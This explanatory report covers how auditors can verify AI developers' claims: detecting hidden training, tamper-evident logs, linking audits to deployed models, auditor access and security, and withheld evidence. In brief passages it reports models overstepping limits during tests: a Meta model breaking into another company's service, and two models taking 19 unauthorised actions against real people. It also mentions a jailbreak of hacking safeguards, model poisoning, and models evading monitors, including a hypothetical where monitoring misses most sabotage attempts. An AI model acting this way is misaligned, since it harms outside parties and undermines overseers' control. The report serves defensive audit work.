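A meter like this could show that training continued after the date a developer said it had stopped. It could not show what the developer was training, and other work with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. The evidence comes from simulated data centres, so somebody still needs to test the method in a real one.

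*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real measurements of the current flowing to GPU hardware. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and then detected all 188 episodes of hidden training mixed in with it, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need a way to combine the readings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning, the monitor may also treat that training as normal and raise no alarm.

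Auditors could also watch the data entering and leaving a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all this traffic while the operator keeps the contents. The auditor later picks random hashes and asks the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device is still a design. It would make the results of secret training harder to send out, but would not detect the training directly or cover a site the auditor did not know about.

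Small changes are hard to detect from computing records. In the poisoning study, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, so training on them used almost no extra computing. A short round of fine-tuning could also go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary experiments. The auditor has to look for such changes in the chain of checkpoint hashes.

### When the developer might be lying

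Replay is most practical when the developer is trying to find an intruder. The developer already has the weights and data, so it can replay random steps without showing either to anyone else. It should do this on separate machines, with a separately reviewed copy of the code. If it reuses the code that the intruder altered, it will get the same wrong result twice and wrongly conclude that the run was not tampered with.

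*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, explains that hashes and exact replay can show that nobody changed a training record afterwards, but not that the program writing it recorded the run accurately. For example, a dishonest developer could carry out a clean run for the auditor and a secret one for its customers. Replaying the clean run would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the secret run, the auditor would have to notice the extra computing or discover that customers were using different weights.

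Brundage and colleagues therefore include training processes and compute allocation among the things auditors may need to see. On their scale, only an audit at the highest level, AAL-4, can rule out significant deception by the developer, and they think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Hardware that records computing use may eventually help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts early versions based on existing commercial chips fairly soon, but says that making them resistant to determined cheating will require more research.

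Until then, developers can make lying harder by committing to their records early. A developer could give the auditor a hash of its data and settings before a run and a hash of each checkpoint during it. The developer could still lie, but it would have to plan the lie before the run and keep it consistent for months, without knowing which steps the auditor would later ask to replay.

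## Keeping audit evidence intact and tied to the right model

Signed checkpoints can show an auditor which weights a training run produced. The auditor then has to test those weights, store the results, and check months later whether customers are still using the model that was tested. Somebody could edit the test records in the meantime, and developers often change a product without changing its name.

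### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can also change its earlier entries. A tamper-evident log exposes such changes because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The example below uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: tester loads the checkpoint | none | 5e1a |
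| 2 | 4 March: model gives dangerous help in 14 of 200 tests | 5e1a | c07b |
| 3 | 5 March: tester sends the results to the auditor | c07b | 92d4 |

A program computes each entry's hash from the rest of the row, including the previous entry's hash. Suppose an engineer later changes 14 to 4 in entry 2. Anyone who then recomputes that entry's hash will get, say, 3f60, which doesn't match the c07b still stored in entry 3.

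*AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI-assisted work. It needs only one file and a checking program that shows which event was altered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds labels for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can list, for example, every decision to release a model between two dates.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

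The engineer could hide the change by recomputing entry 3 as well. Even in a log with a million entries, a computer could quickly recompute every entry after the change, and the new chain would pass every check. The engineer could also delete entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops an intruder who can write to the file but lacks the key, though not an administrator who controls both the file and the key. The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries.

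If the developer had sent the auditor the final hash, 92d4, and the entry count, 3, on 5 March, the auditor could later detect either trick. The rebuilt chain would end in a different hash, and the shortened one would have only two entries. The auditor would not need a copy of the log until it was ready to check the entries.

The developer has to send hashes of the log often, because anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last hash. If the developer sends one at midnight, somebody who breaks in at noon can rewrite that morning's entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for logging what AI agents do that posts hashes to a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). The system also encrypts the entries and lets the owner reveal them one at a time, so a developer could show an auditor the records of one test without revealing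 the rest. For a single audit, emailing the auditor a hash every hour might be enough.

### False and missing entries

A log cannot show that its entries were true when they were written. If the tester had written 4 instead of 14 on 4 March, the chain would protect the false number just as well. *Agent Flight Recorder* also states that its design does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the log.

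Missing entries may be the bigger problem, because a developer can mislead an auditor without recording anything false. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research which found that one frontier developer tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A log of that variant alone would be accurate, but an auditor reading it wouldn't learn that the score was the best of 27.

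The auditor can avoid much of this by running the important tests itself. Otherwise it should compare the log with records that a different team controls. If the servers counted 1,000 test requests and the log contains 200, the developer has to explain the other 800. Logging the start of each test, before anyone knows the result, also makes it easy to spot tests that start and never finish.

### Custody, retention and deletion

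A hash is of little use unless someone has kept the file it came from. An investigator repeating a disputed test would need the exact checkpoint, the filters and instructions used with it, the test questions and the model's answers. The developer should keep its share of this material for as long as anyone relies on the audit, and for some time afterwards in case of disputes. If customers are still using a model in 2028 because of a 2026 audit, two years of storage is too short.

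Storing a few extra terabytes is cheap for a frontier developer, but every stored checkpoint is another copy that somebody could steal. The checkpoint should therefore stay in a weight enclave, and the auditor should hold only its hash. The auditor should store its private test questions itself, because a developer that has them could train the next model on them, even by accident. Whenever one side gives evidence to the other, both can sign its hash, so that neither can later claim to have sent or received something else.

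The developer also has to decide who may delete evidence. An engineer whose model failed a test should not be able to erase the result. A sensible rule would require each deletion to be logged and approved by two people, at least one of them from outside the team that built the model. The contract with the auditor should require the developer to suspend routine deletion as soon as anyone suspects tampering.

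Privacy law can require a developer to delete some records, such as customers' conversations that testers used as examples. If the log holds only a hash of each conversation, the developer can delete the conversation without breaking the chain. But somebody could still work out what a short conversation said by guessing its text and checking whether the hash of the guess matches the one in the log. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each conversation before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the conversation.

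### The same name can refer to different systems

Even with perfect records, an auditor has to know which system the records describe. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that a safety claim needs a reliable link to the exact system tested. That system includes the weights, standing instructions, filters, settings and the software that runs them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) adds that the same checkpoint can behave differently across regions, customer groups or dates, and that two different checkpoints can be set up to behave alike. An auditor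 therefore has to record the whole configuration and the date.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether outsiders could track changes using a code that OpenAI returned with some API responses to identify the configuration behind them. They sent the same request repeatedly under six model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 codes. Responses under each name contained between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the six names included a date, which many researchers take to mean the model is fixed.

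These results show that an outsider cannot use the code to find out whether the tested system is still in use. They do not show that OpenAI changed the weights. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, so a new code might only mean that a different kind of server handled the request. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated.

### When outside testers get a different version

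Developers' reports show that outside testers often receive a version of a model that customers never use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested an early snapshot of the model, while most of the company's own results come from the final checkpoint. xAI's earlier *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results only for a "near-final release checkpoint".

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a "representative checkpoint" of the final model. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against misuse for hacking and took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had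 a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks confirmed in separate outside campaigns, which is some reassurance but doesn't replace the institute's missing check.

Tested and deployed versions can also differ for good reasons. OpenAI has given the same institute variants with some guardrails removed and let it switch off individual safeguards, which helps testers find weaknesses that other safeguards would hide. The auditor only has to say which version each result applies to.

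### How an accurate audit can describe the wrong system

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests to checkpoint A. The model refuses 900 of them, and a separate filter stops 95 of the remaining 100. Five requests succeed, so the auditor reports a success rate of 0.5%.

Before release, the developer trains the model a little more because it refuses too many harmless questions. The new version, checkpoint B, refuses only 800 of the 1,000 dangerous requests. Another team moves business customers to a faster filter that catches 80% of what reaches it. Of the 200 requests that get past the model, the filter stops 160 and lets 40 through. That is 4% of the 1,000 requests, eight times the rate the auditor reported.

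The report is still accurate for checkpoint A with the old filter, but customers who rely on it are using a different system under the same name, even though nobody has lied or broken into anything. Several methods could reveal the mismatch without giving an outsider the weights.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | The developer reports the same files as during the audit | The developer computed the hashes honestly and its servers use those files |
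| Statistical tests of outputs | Current answers resemble those of the audited model | The operator has not recognised the test and treated it differently |
| Attested tests | A particular model and set of tests produced the result | The chip maker, and any software that nobody inspected |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights that the developer committed to reach a stated score | Customers receive those weights, and the score measures something useful |

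### Matching hashes

If the auditor recorded the hash of checkpoint A, a check before release would show that checkpoint B had replaced it, but would not detect the new filter, which is not part of the weights. If the developer had kept checkpoint A and changed only the filter, 20 requests would have succeeded instead of five, and the hash of the weights would still have matched. The developer should hash a complete list of the parts that affect safety, including the filters, their settings and the standing instructions.

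Hashing the model files takes little effort and should catch most honest mistakes. It is weak against a dishonest operator, who can hash the approved files and load different ones. Engineers also often compress a model to make it run faster, which changes its hash, and somebody then has to show that the compressed copy came from the audited checkpoint.

### Statistical tests of a model's answers

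An auditor can also send questions to the public service and compare the answers with those of the audited model. In the example, repeating all 1,000 requests would make the fall from 900 refusals to 800 obvious. With only 50 requests, the auditor would expect about 45 refusals from A and 40 from B, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending hundreds of dangerous requests might also get the auditor's account closed unless the developer knows about the test, and a dishonest developer who knows about it can prepare for it.

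Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect whether a provider has swapped one model for another. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by compressed versions of them. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Another test, which compared the overall pattern of answers, did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed model for only a fifth of the answers.

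The probabilities that a model assigns to each word reveal more about its identity than its text alone, but many providers do not publish them in full. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model to compare them against. A provider can defeat many tests by recognising well-known questions and sending only those to the claimed model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on the older tests but still needs the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising that model would find each answer from the service. For an answer with L tokens, the score is

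z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over t = 1 to L.

Here sₜ is how surprising token t is, Hₜ is the average surprise at that point under the claimed model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The claimed model would be unlikely to write an answer that scores above 3. Honest providers use different settings, so the method first adjusts for how randomly the service samples tokens. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the total with a threshold set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

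The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a provider secretly used another model for 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But at that rate it completely missed the previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help. This failure matters to auditors who need to tell apart two checkpoints of one model, because the checkpoints may be even more alike.

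An outside auditor does not have the weights of a closed model, but the developer could run the scoring program inside its weight enclave on answers the auditor has collected. The auditor would then have to trust the program or ask for an attestation of it.

Legitimate changes complicate all these tests. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods either accused honest providers after authorised changes or missed models derived from the claimed one. It proposes that the provider list its authorised configurations in advance, so that the auditor can check whether any one of them explains all the evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor instead holds secret verification material and examines only the user-visible summaries of the model's reasoning.

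Ristea and Mavroudis recommend combining public questions, which let anyone repeat the check, with private ones that change over time. If the answers to the private questions show a change that the answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have prepared for the test. They think such checks can reveal ordinary changes but cannot prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to hide a switch.

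### Attestable Audits

Attestation gives the auditor stronger evidence because a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to connect the model, the test and the service offered to the public.

1. If the model has to be smaller for the test, a protected environment on the chip compresses it. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and the compressed copy.
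2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a protected environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The environment runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement linking it to the hashes of the model, questions and code. A public log stores the statement.
3. When a customer later uses the service, another protected environment loads the model and checks its hash against the log. It refuses to run a model that does not match, and attaches signed evidence to each answer.

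The last step would stop checkpoint B from answering under checkpoint A's audit result. It would detect the weaker filter only if the filter were part of the software the chip measures.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without GPUs. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The signed statement correctly linked the test to the model that was tested, but that model was noticeably weaker than the uncompressed one.

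The paper puts the cost of the protected test at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but this appears too low given the paper's own prices. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor, while 21.7 is the ratio of the unprotected processor's cost to the GPU's. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens per second, which is far too slow for testing a frontier model.

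Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so people can choose whose attestation to believe. But each additional system is another place where the weights or test questions could leak.

### A commercial model and secret test questions

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with confidential computing. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions that no model had processed before, covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test combined Google's weights and AVERI's questions only inside the protected environment, and AVERI staff judged the answers. Google also ran a similar test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

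The design lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden code uses only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so nobody could check all the code in this way. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends, even though it was trying to keep its questions from Google.

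Speed is no longer a strong objection for models that fit on one GPU. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% but report no measurement of their own. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 and found that protection reduced its total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an overhead under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay for users and advises developers to measure each model separately.

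Frontier models need many GPUs, but Trask and colleagues leave protected tests across many machines to future work. For now, they regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and both would take time even if the hardware were perfect.

The Google test shows that a developer and an auditor can keep their secrets from each other fairly well. It does not show that the tested model is the one customers use. That would require attestation in the public service too, which some companies have started to provide. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure has a confidential AI service with a public list of approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anyone can check the service's attestation against the list. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that attestation does not protect against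 a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof of a test result does not depend on trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove that a model with fixed, secret weights reaches a stated score on public test data. Liang and colleagues' method works on the same principle and reveals the model's architecture to the auditor but not its weights.

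The developer can give customers and regulators the same proof, which they can check without a large computer. Liang and colleagues also allow for proofs that compare two checkpoints, which might help an auditor decide whether an update needs a new audit.

But a valid proof about checkpoint A would remain valid after the developer switched to checkpoint B. To show which model customers were using, the developer would have to provide a separate proof for each answer, and Cai and colleagues judge the overhead of such proofs substantial for large models. Safety tests also require someone to judge whether an answer is dangerous. If another model does the judging, the developer would need to prove that model's work as well.

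### Who checks the public service

A developer could satisfy all these checks on the servers that the auditor examines and send customers to different ones. The design by Schnabl and colleagues prevents this only if customers' own software verifies the evidence attached to each answer. Most people will never check it themselves, so their app or browser would have to do so and warn them when the evidence is missing.

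Until services work this way, an auditor can combine easier checks. It can compare hashes of the full configuration before release, ask for a record of every later change, and send private questions at unpredictable times from ordinary accounts. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend continuous automated monitoring of an API's behavior and configuration changes. These checks would probably have caught both changes in the example, but they would be much less reliable against a developer trying to hide its changes.

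## Letting auditors in without creating a new weakness

Auditors who examine a frontier model closely need many of the things a thief would want, such as an account with access to the model, documents on how the developer trained it, and sometimes the weights. Even honest auditors add risk, because an intruder can steal their passwords, break into their networks or recruit their staff.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a model's weights in a given year. It sends copies to three auditors with weaker security, each of which has a 5% chance of losing its copy. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy rises to about 16%.

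Sharing a model with approved outsiders has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) discuss this and other cases in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, with support from Google. None of their cases shows a safety auditor deliberately stealing weights, and they acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical.

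### Four ways to give an auditor access

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word, and may let the auditor fine-tune the model. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. The risk also depends on where the auditor works and what can leave the room.

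| Form of access | What the auditor can learn | What could leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface | How the model answers, and perhaps how it changes with fine-tuning | Answers that help a rival imitate the model, and ways around its safeguards | The auditor cannot check training records or look inside the model |
| Supervised work on site | How the company trains, tests and monitors its models | Research insights that the auditor remembers or writes down | The company can watch the auditor work |
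| A sealed computing environment | The results of approved tests on the real weights | Whatever the results reveal, or more if the environment has a flaw | Somebody has to review every new test |
| Full access to weights | What happens inside the model, and what it can do without safeguards | The whole model | The auditor needs security as strong as the developer's |

An interface is the cheapest option and the easiest to shut off. The developer can also cap the auditor's usage. If an audit needs 20 million tokens of answers and the cap is 25 million, a thief with the auditor's login can collect at most 25 million, which limits the training data available for distilling the model. But the auditor sees only what the model does and may misjudge why. Hurel and colleagues cite research finding that black-box explanations can confuse causes, partly because the tester doesn't know how the developer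 designed the model.

An auditor on site can read logs and internal test results, and talk to the engineers who produced them. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The company also supplied their hardware and workspace. Company laptops make it harder to carry files away, though they could also let Anthropic see which files the evaluators open.

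The other danger on site is that the auditor learns the company's methods. The RUSI report rates access to training data and methods as high risk because it could help a rival build a similar model. Escorts reduce this risk, and an auditor in a Red Zone would usually have one under the SL5 draft. But an engineer may not want to describe a failed safety test in front of an escort, so the developer could hold the interviews in an ordinary meeting room, where the auditor can speak to staff alone.

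A sealed computing environment uses confidential computing to run the auditor's tests on the weights without revealing either side's secrets to the other. AVERI's test of a Google model worked roughly this way. This approach suits a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation, where each surprising result can lead to a new test that somebody has to approve. The developer also has to limit what the environment outputs. A single score reveals little about the weights, but detailed measurements from inside the model could reveal much more.

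Full access allows the most thorough audit. An auditor can study the calculations behind a suspicious answer, or train away the model's refusals to see what a thief could do with it. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. The developer can avoid most of this risk by giving the auditor a separate copy to modify and deleting it afterwards, so no altered weights reach customers.

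An auditor can have full access by going to the weight enclave and doing the analysis there, so the weights need not be sent to the auditor's office. Working inside the enclave also fits better with a cap on outgoing data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 numbers for every token, stored in 2 bytes each. Recording all of them for a 1,000-token answer takes 2 gigabytes, and sending that out under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would take more than five hours. An auditor who finishes the analysis inside needs to take out only a few pages of findings.

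How much access an audit needs depends on the claim it is checking. An interface may be enough to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. To check whether the company's monitoring works, the auditor probably has to see the monitoring system and the cases it missed. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that documents describe how a system should work but reveal less about how it performs under stress.

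The industry body nevertheless wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, with particular protection for training data and weights. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal parts of a model where appropriate. The same access could meet both requirements if developers and auditors agreed on what an audit needed. Hurel and colleagues found no agreed standard, so each developer and auditor has to negotiate how much access to allow.

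### The auditor's own security

The Frontier Model Forum expects auditors to demonstrate "security readiness" before they get access. That means confidentiality agreements, strict data-handling rules and strong controls over who can see sensitive material. The Forum wants particular care when an auditor receives a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, because a thief would find such a model more useful.

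The RUSI report recommends that the developer assess the auditor's security and screen its staff before the work starts. During the audit, those staff should log in with hardware security keys, have access only to the systems they need, and work in sessions that the developer logs and reviews. Afterwards, their credentials should expire automatically, someone should check for forgotten accounts, and the auditor should destroy the data it no longer has a right to hold. The contract should also require each side to report a breach.

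The last steps of an audit are easy to neglect because everyone has moved on to other work. If an account still works six months later, no legitimate user is logging in who might notice an intruder. Hurel and colleagues therefore treat stolen credentials and lingering access as risks for every kind of audit, even one that uses only an interface.

Some of these controls conflict with a good audit. If the developer reviews every session, it can read the auditor's secret test questions. One solution is to show the developer the time and volume of the requests but seal their contents in a protected log. Both sides would have to agree to open the log, with a quick procedure for suspected theft. Destroying data can also leave nothing to examine in a later dispute, unless the developer keeps the full evidence in its enclave.

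The RUSI report's table of controls assigns each control either to the developer or to the developer and auditor jointly. Joint responsibility is reasonable for a contract but risky for a daily task such as removing old accounts, because each side may assume the other has done it. Naming one person as responsible for each task would help.

Auditors' mistakes can also let the model itself cause trouble. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a Meta model had gained internet access during a hacking test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test wrongly. The model then broke into another company's service. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a confined environment for running programs. That matters for judging the model, but the tester still made the error.

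Nolan also reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. If a skilled government institute needed to strengthen its test environment, a developer has good reason to inspect a small auditor's environment before the first test.

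However, strict security requirements could exclude small auditors. A university team may have the best expert on a particular risk but no money for guarded rooms. The developer can help by providing the secure workspace and equipment, as Anthropic did for METR, although the team then depends more on the company it is examining.

### Government review before release in the United States

Governments also want access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

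Under the order, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, but partners may receive the model before the public does. If they receive it two weeks earlier, the government could start its review about six weeks before the public launch.

The executive order requires appropriate protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against hackers and insiders. It creates no licensing requirement, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the government cannot veto a launch. The order does not require developers to hand over their weights. The law firm expects developers to negotiate what they hand over, who receives it, and how the recipients handle weights and trade secrets.

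On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to companies at the White House. They did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would reduce the chance of reviewing one version and releasing another.

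The framework would also limit employees' access to the model, but the reports do not make clear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, in which case the rule could limit a company's internal use of a powerful model before anyone outside the company has examined it. If it means government staff, the rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

Storage rules and access logs are sensible protections, but outsiders can't judge whether they are strong enough. Several officials from different parts of the administration would take part in the review, so many people could be authorised to use the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies still did not know who would review the models or have access to them. Officials had not let the companies photograph or scan the framework's final text at the August meeting, so they were relying largely on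 memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text by 10 September.

Nolan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The government has a fair reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. It is less clear why the government should hide the general rules for storing a model and recording who uses it.

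Critics also doubt that the arrangement is truly voluntary. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls it a soft compliance system and argues that a company could not really refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved them one by one. That happened before the framework was ready, but it would make a company think carefully before refusing a review.

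Government reviewers may know more than private auditors about hostile states' methods, and many already hold security clearances. But their review would not replace a safety audit. The order focuses on hacking, while an audit might also cover biological weapons or misalignment, and the public may never learn the results of classified tests. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the order gives no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests models for safety.

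### Security as an excuse for withholding evidence

A developer that decides which evidence is too sensitive to share can influence what the audit finds. It has reasons to hide bad results, and the same evidence may be both dangerous to share and embarrassing. A detailed example of a model evading the developer's monitoring could teach an attacker how to do it, but it is also some of the best evidence that the monitoring is weak. If the developer removes every such example, the system will look safer to the public than it is.

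In an assessment published in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August risk report. They still thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But a reader with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

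The case shows that withheld evidence can change an expert's view, so a developer's assurance that its redactions are unimportant isn't enough. It does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples to protect its reputation. Anthropic gave them to the reviewers, and its feedback led Jurkovic and colleagues to make only minor changes, none of which altered their conclusions.

Redacting evidence does more damage when the evidence is open to interpretation than when it is one clear measurement that any competent auditor would read the same way. In METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the evidence differently, but the redactions kept them from seeing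 it.

Employees can also become afraid to share evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

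The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

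There is too little public evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor a file that company policy forbids sharing. A company can also apply a real policy more harshly to people whose disclosures it dislikes. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

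The dispute could harm later audits whichever account is right. The researchers told OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly. An engineer who is unsure what the company allows may now tell an auditor only what is in the official documents. So before an audit begins, the developer should write down what staff may share, through which channel, and whom they can ask when unsure. Someone outside the team under examination should handle any alleged breach, and the auditor should be able to give evidence about what it asked for.

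### Sharing evidence without publishing it

A developer can often protect a secret while letting a few carefully vetted assessors see the full evidence and publishing less. Hurel and colleagues suggest matching each evaluator's access to their clearance or to the scope of the test. Limited access addresses the fear of leaks better than a blanket refusal, because the developer can screen assessors and require them to work on its equipment.

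Vetting should not let the developer choose friendly auditors. A developer that rejects an assessor should have to give a security reason to an independent party, who can check whether it is sound. Relying on government clearances would exclude many foreign experts. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can yet carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so losing even a few good candidates would matter.

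The developer can also divide the evidence into tiers. Suppose its monitoring misses 12 of 20 attempts by a model to sabotage a test project. The public report could give that figure and describe the kinds of failure. The auditor would receive all 20 records, but could read the monitor's exact instructions only on the developer's premises. Readers would know that the safeguard is weak without getting a guide to evading it. METR drew on more than one tier of evidence in its November review of Anthropic's report on automated research.

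Someone also has to tell the public what is missing. In both of its November publications on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In its earlier assessment of four companies, METR similarly reported that, except where noted, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such statements are more useful than a developer's own assurance because they come from people who have seen the redacted evidence and did not decide what to redact.

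A fuller record could list each redaction's general subject, the reason for it, who requested it, and whether the auditor agreed. It could also give a date for reconsidering the decision, because a research method that would help a competitor in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028. If the auditor publishes a hash of the full report at the start, readers can later check that the released text is the original.

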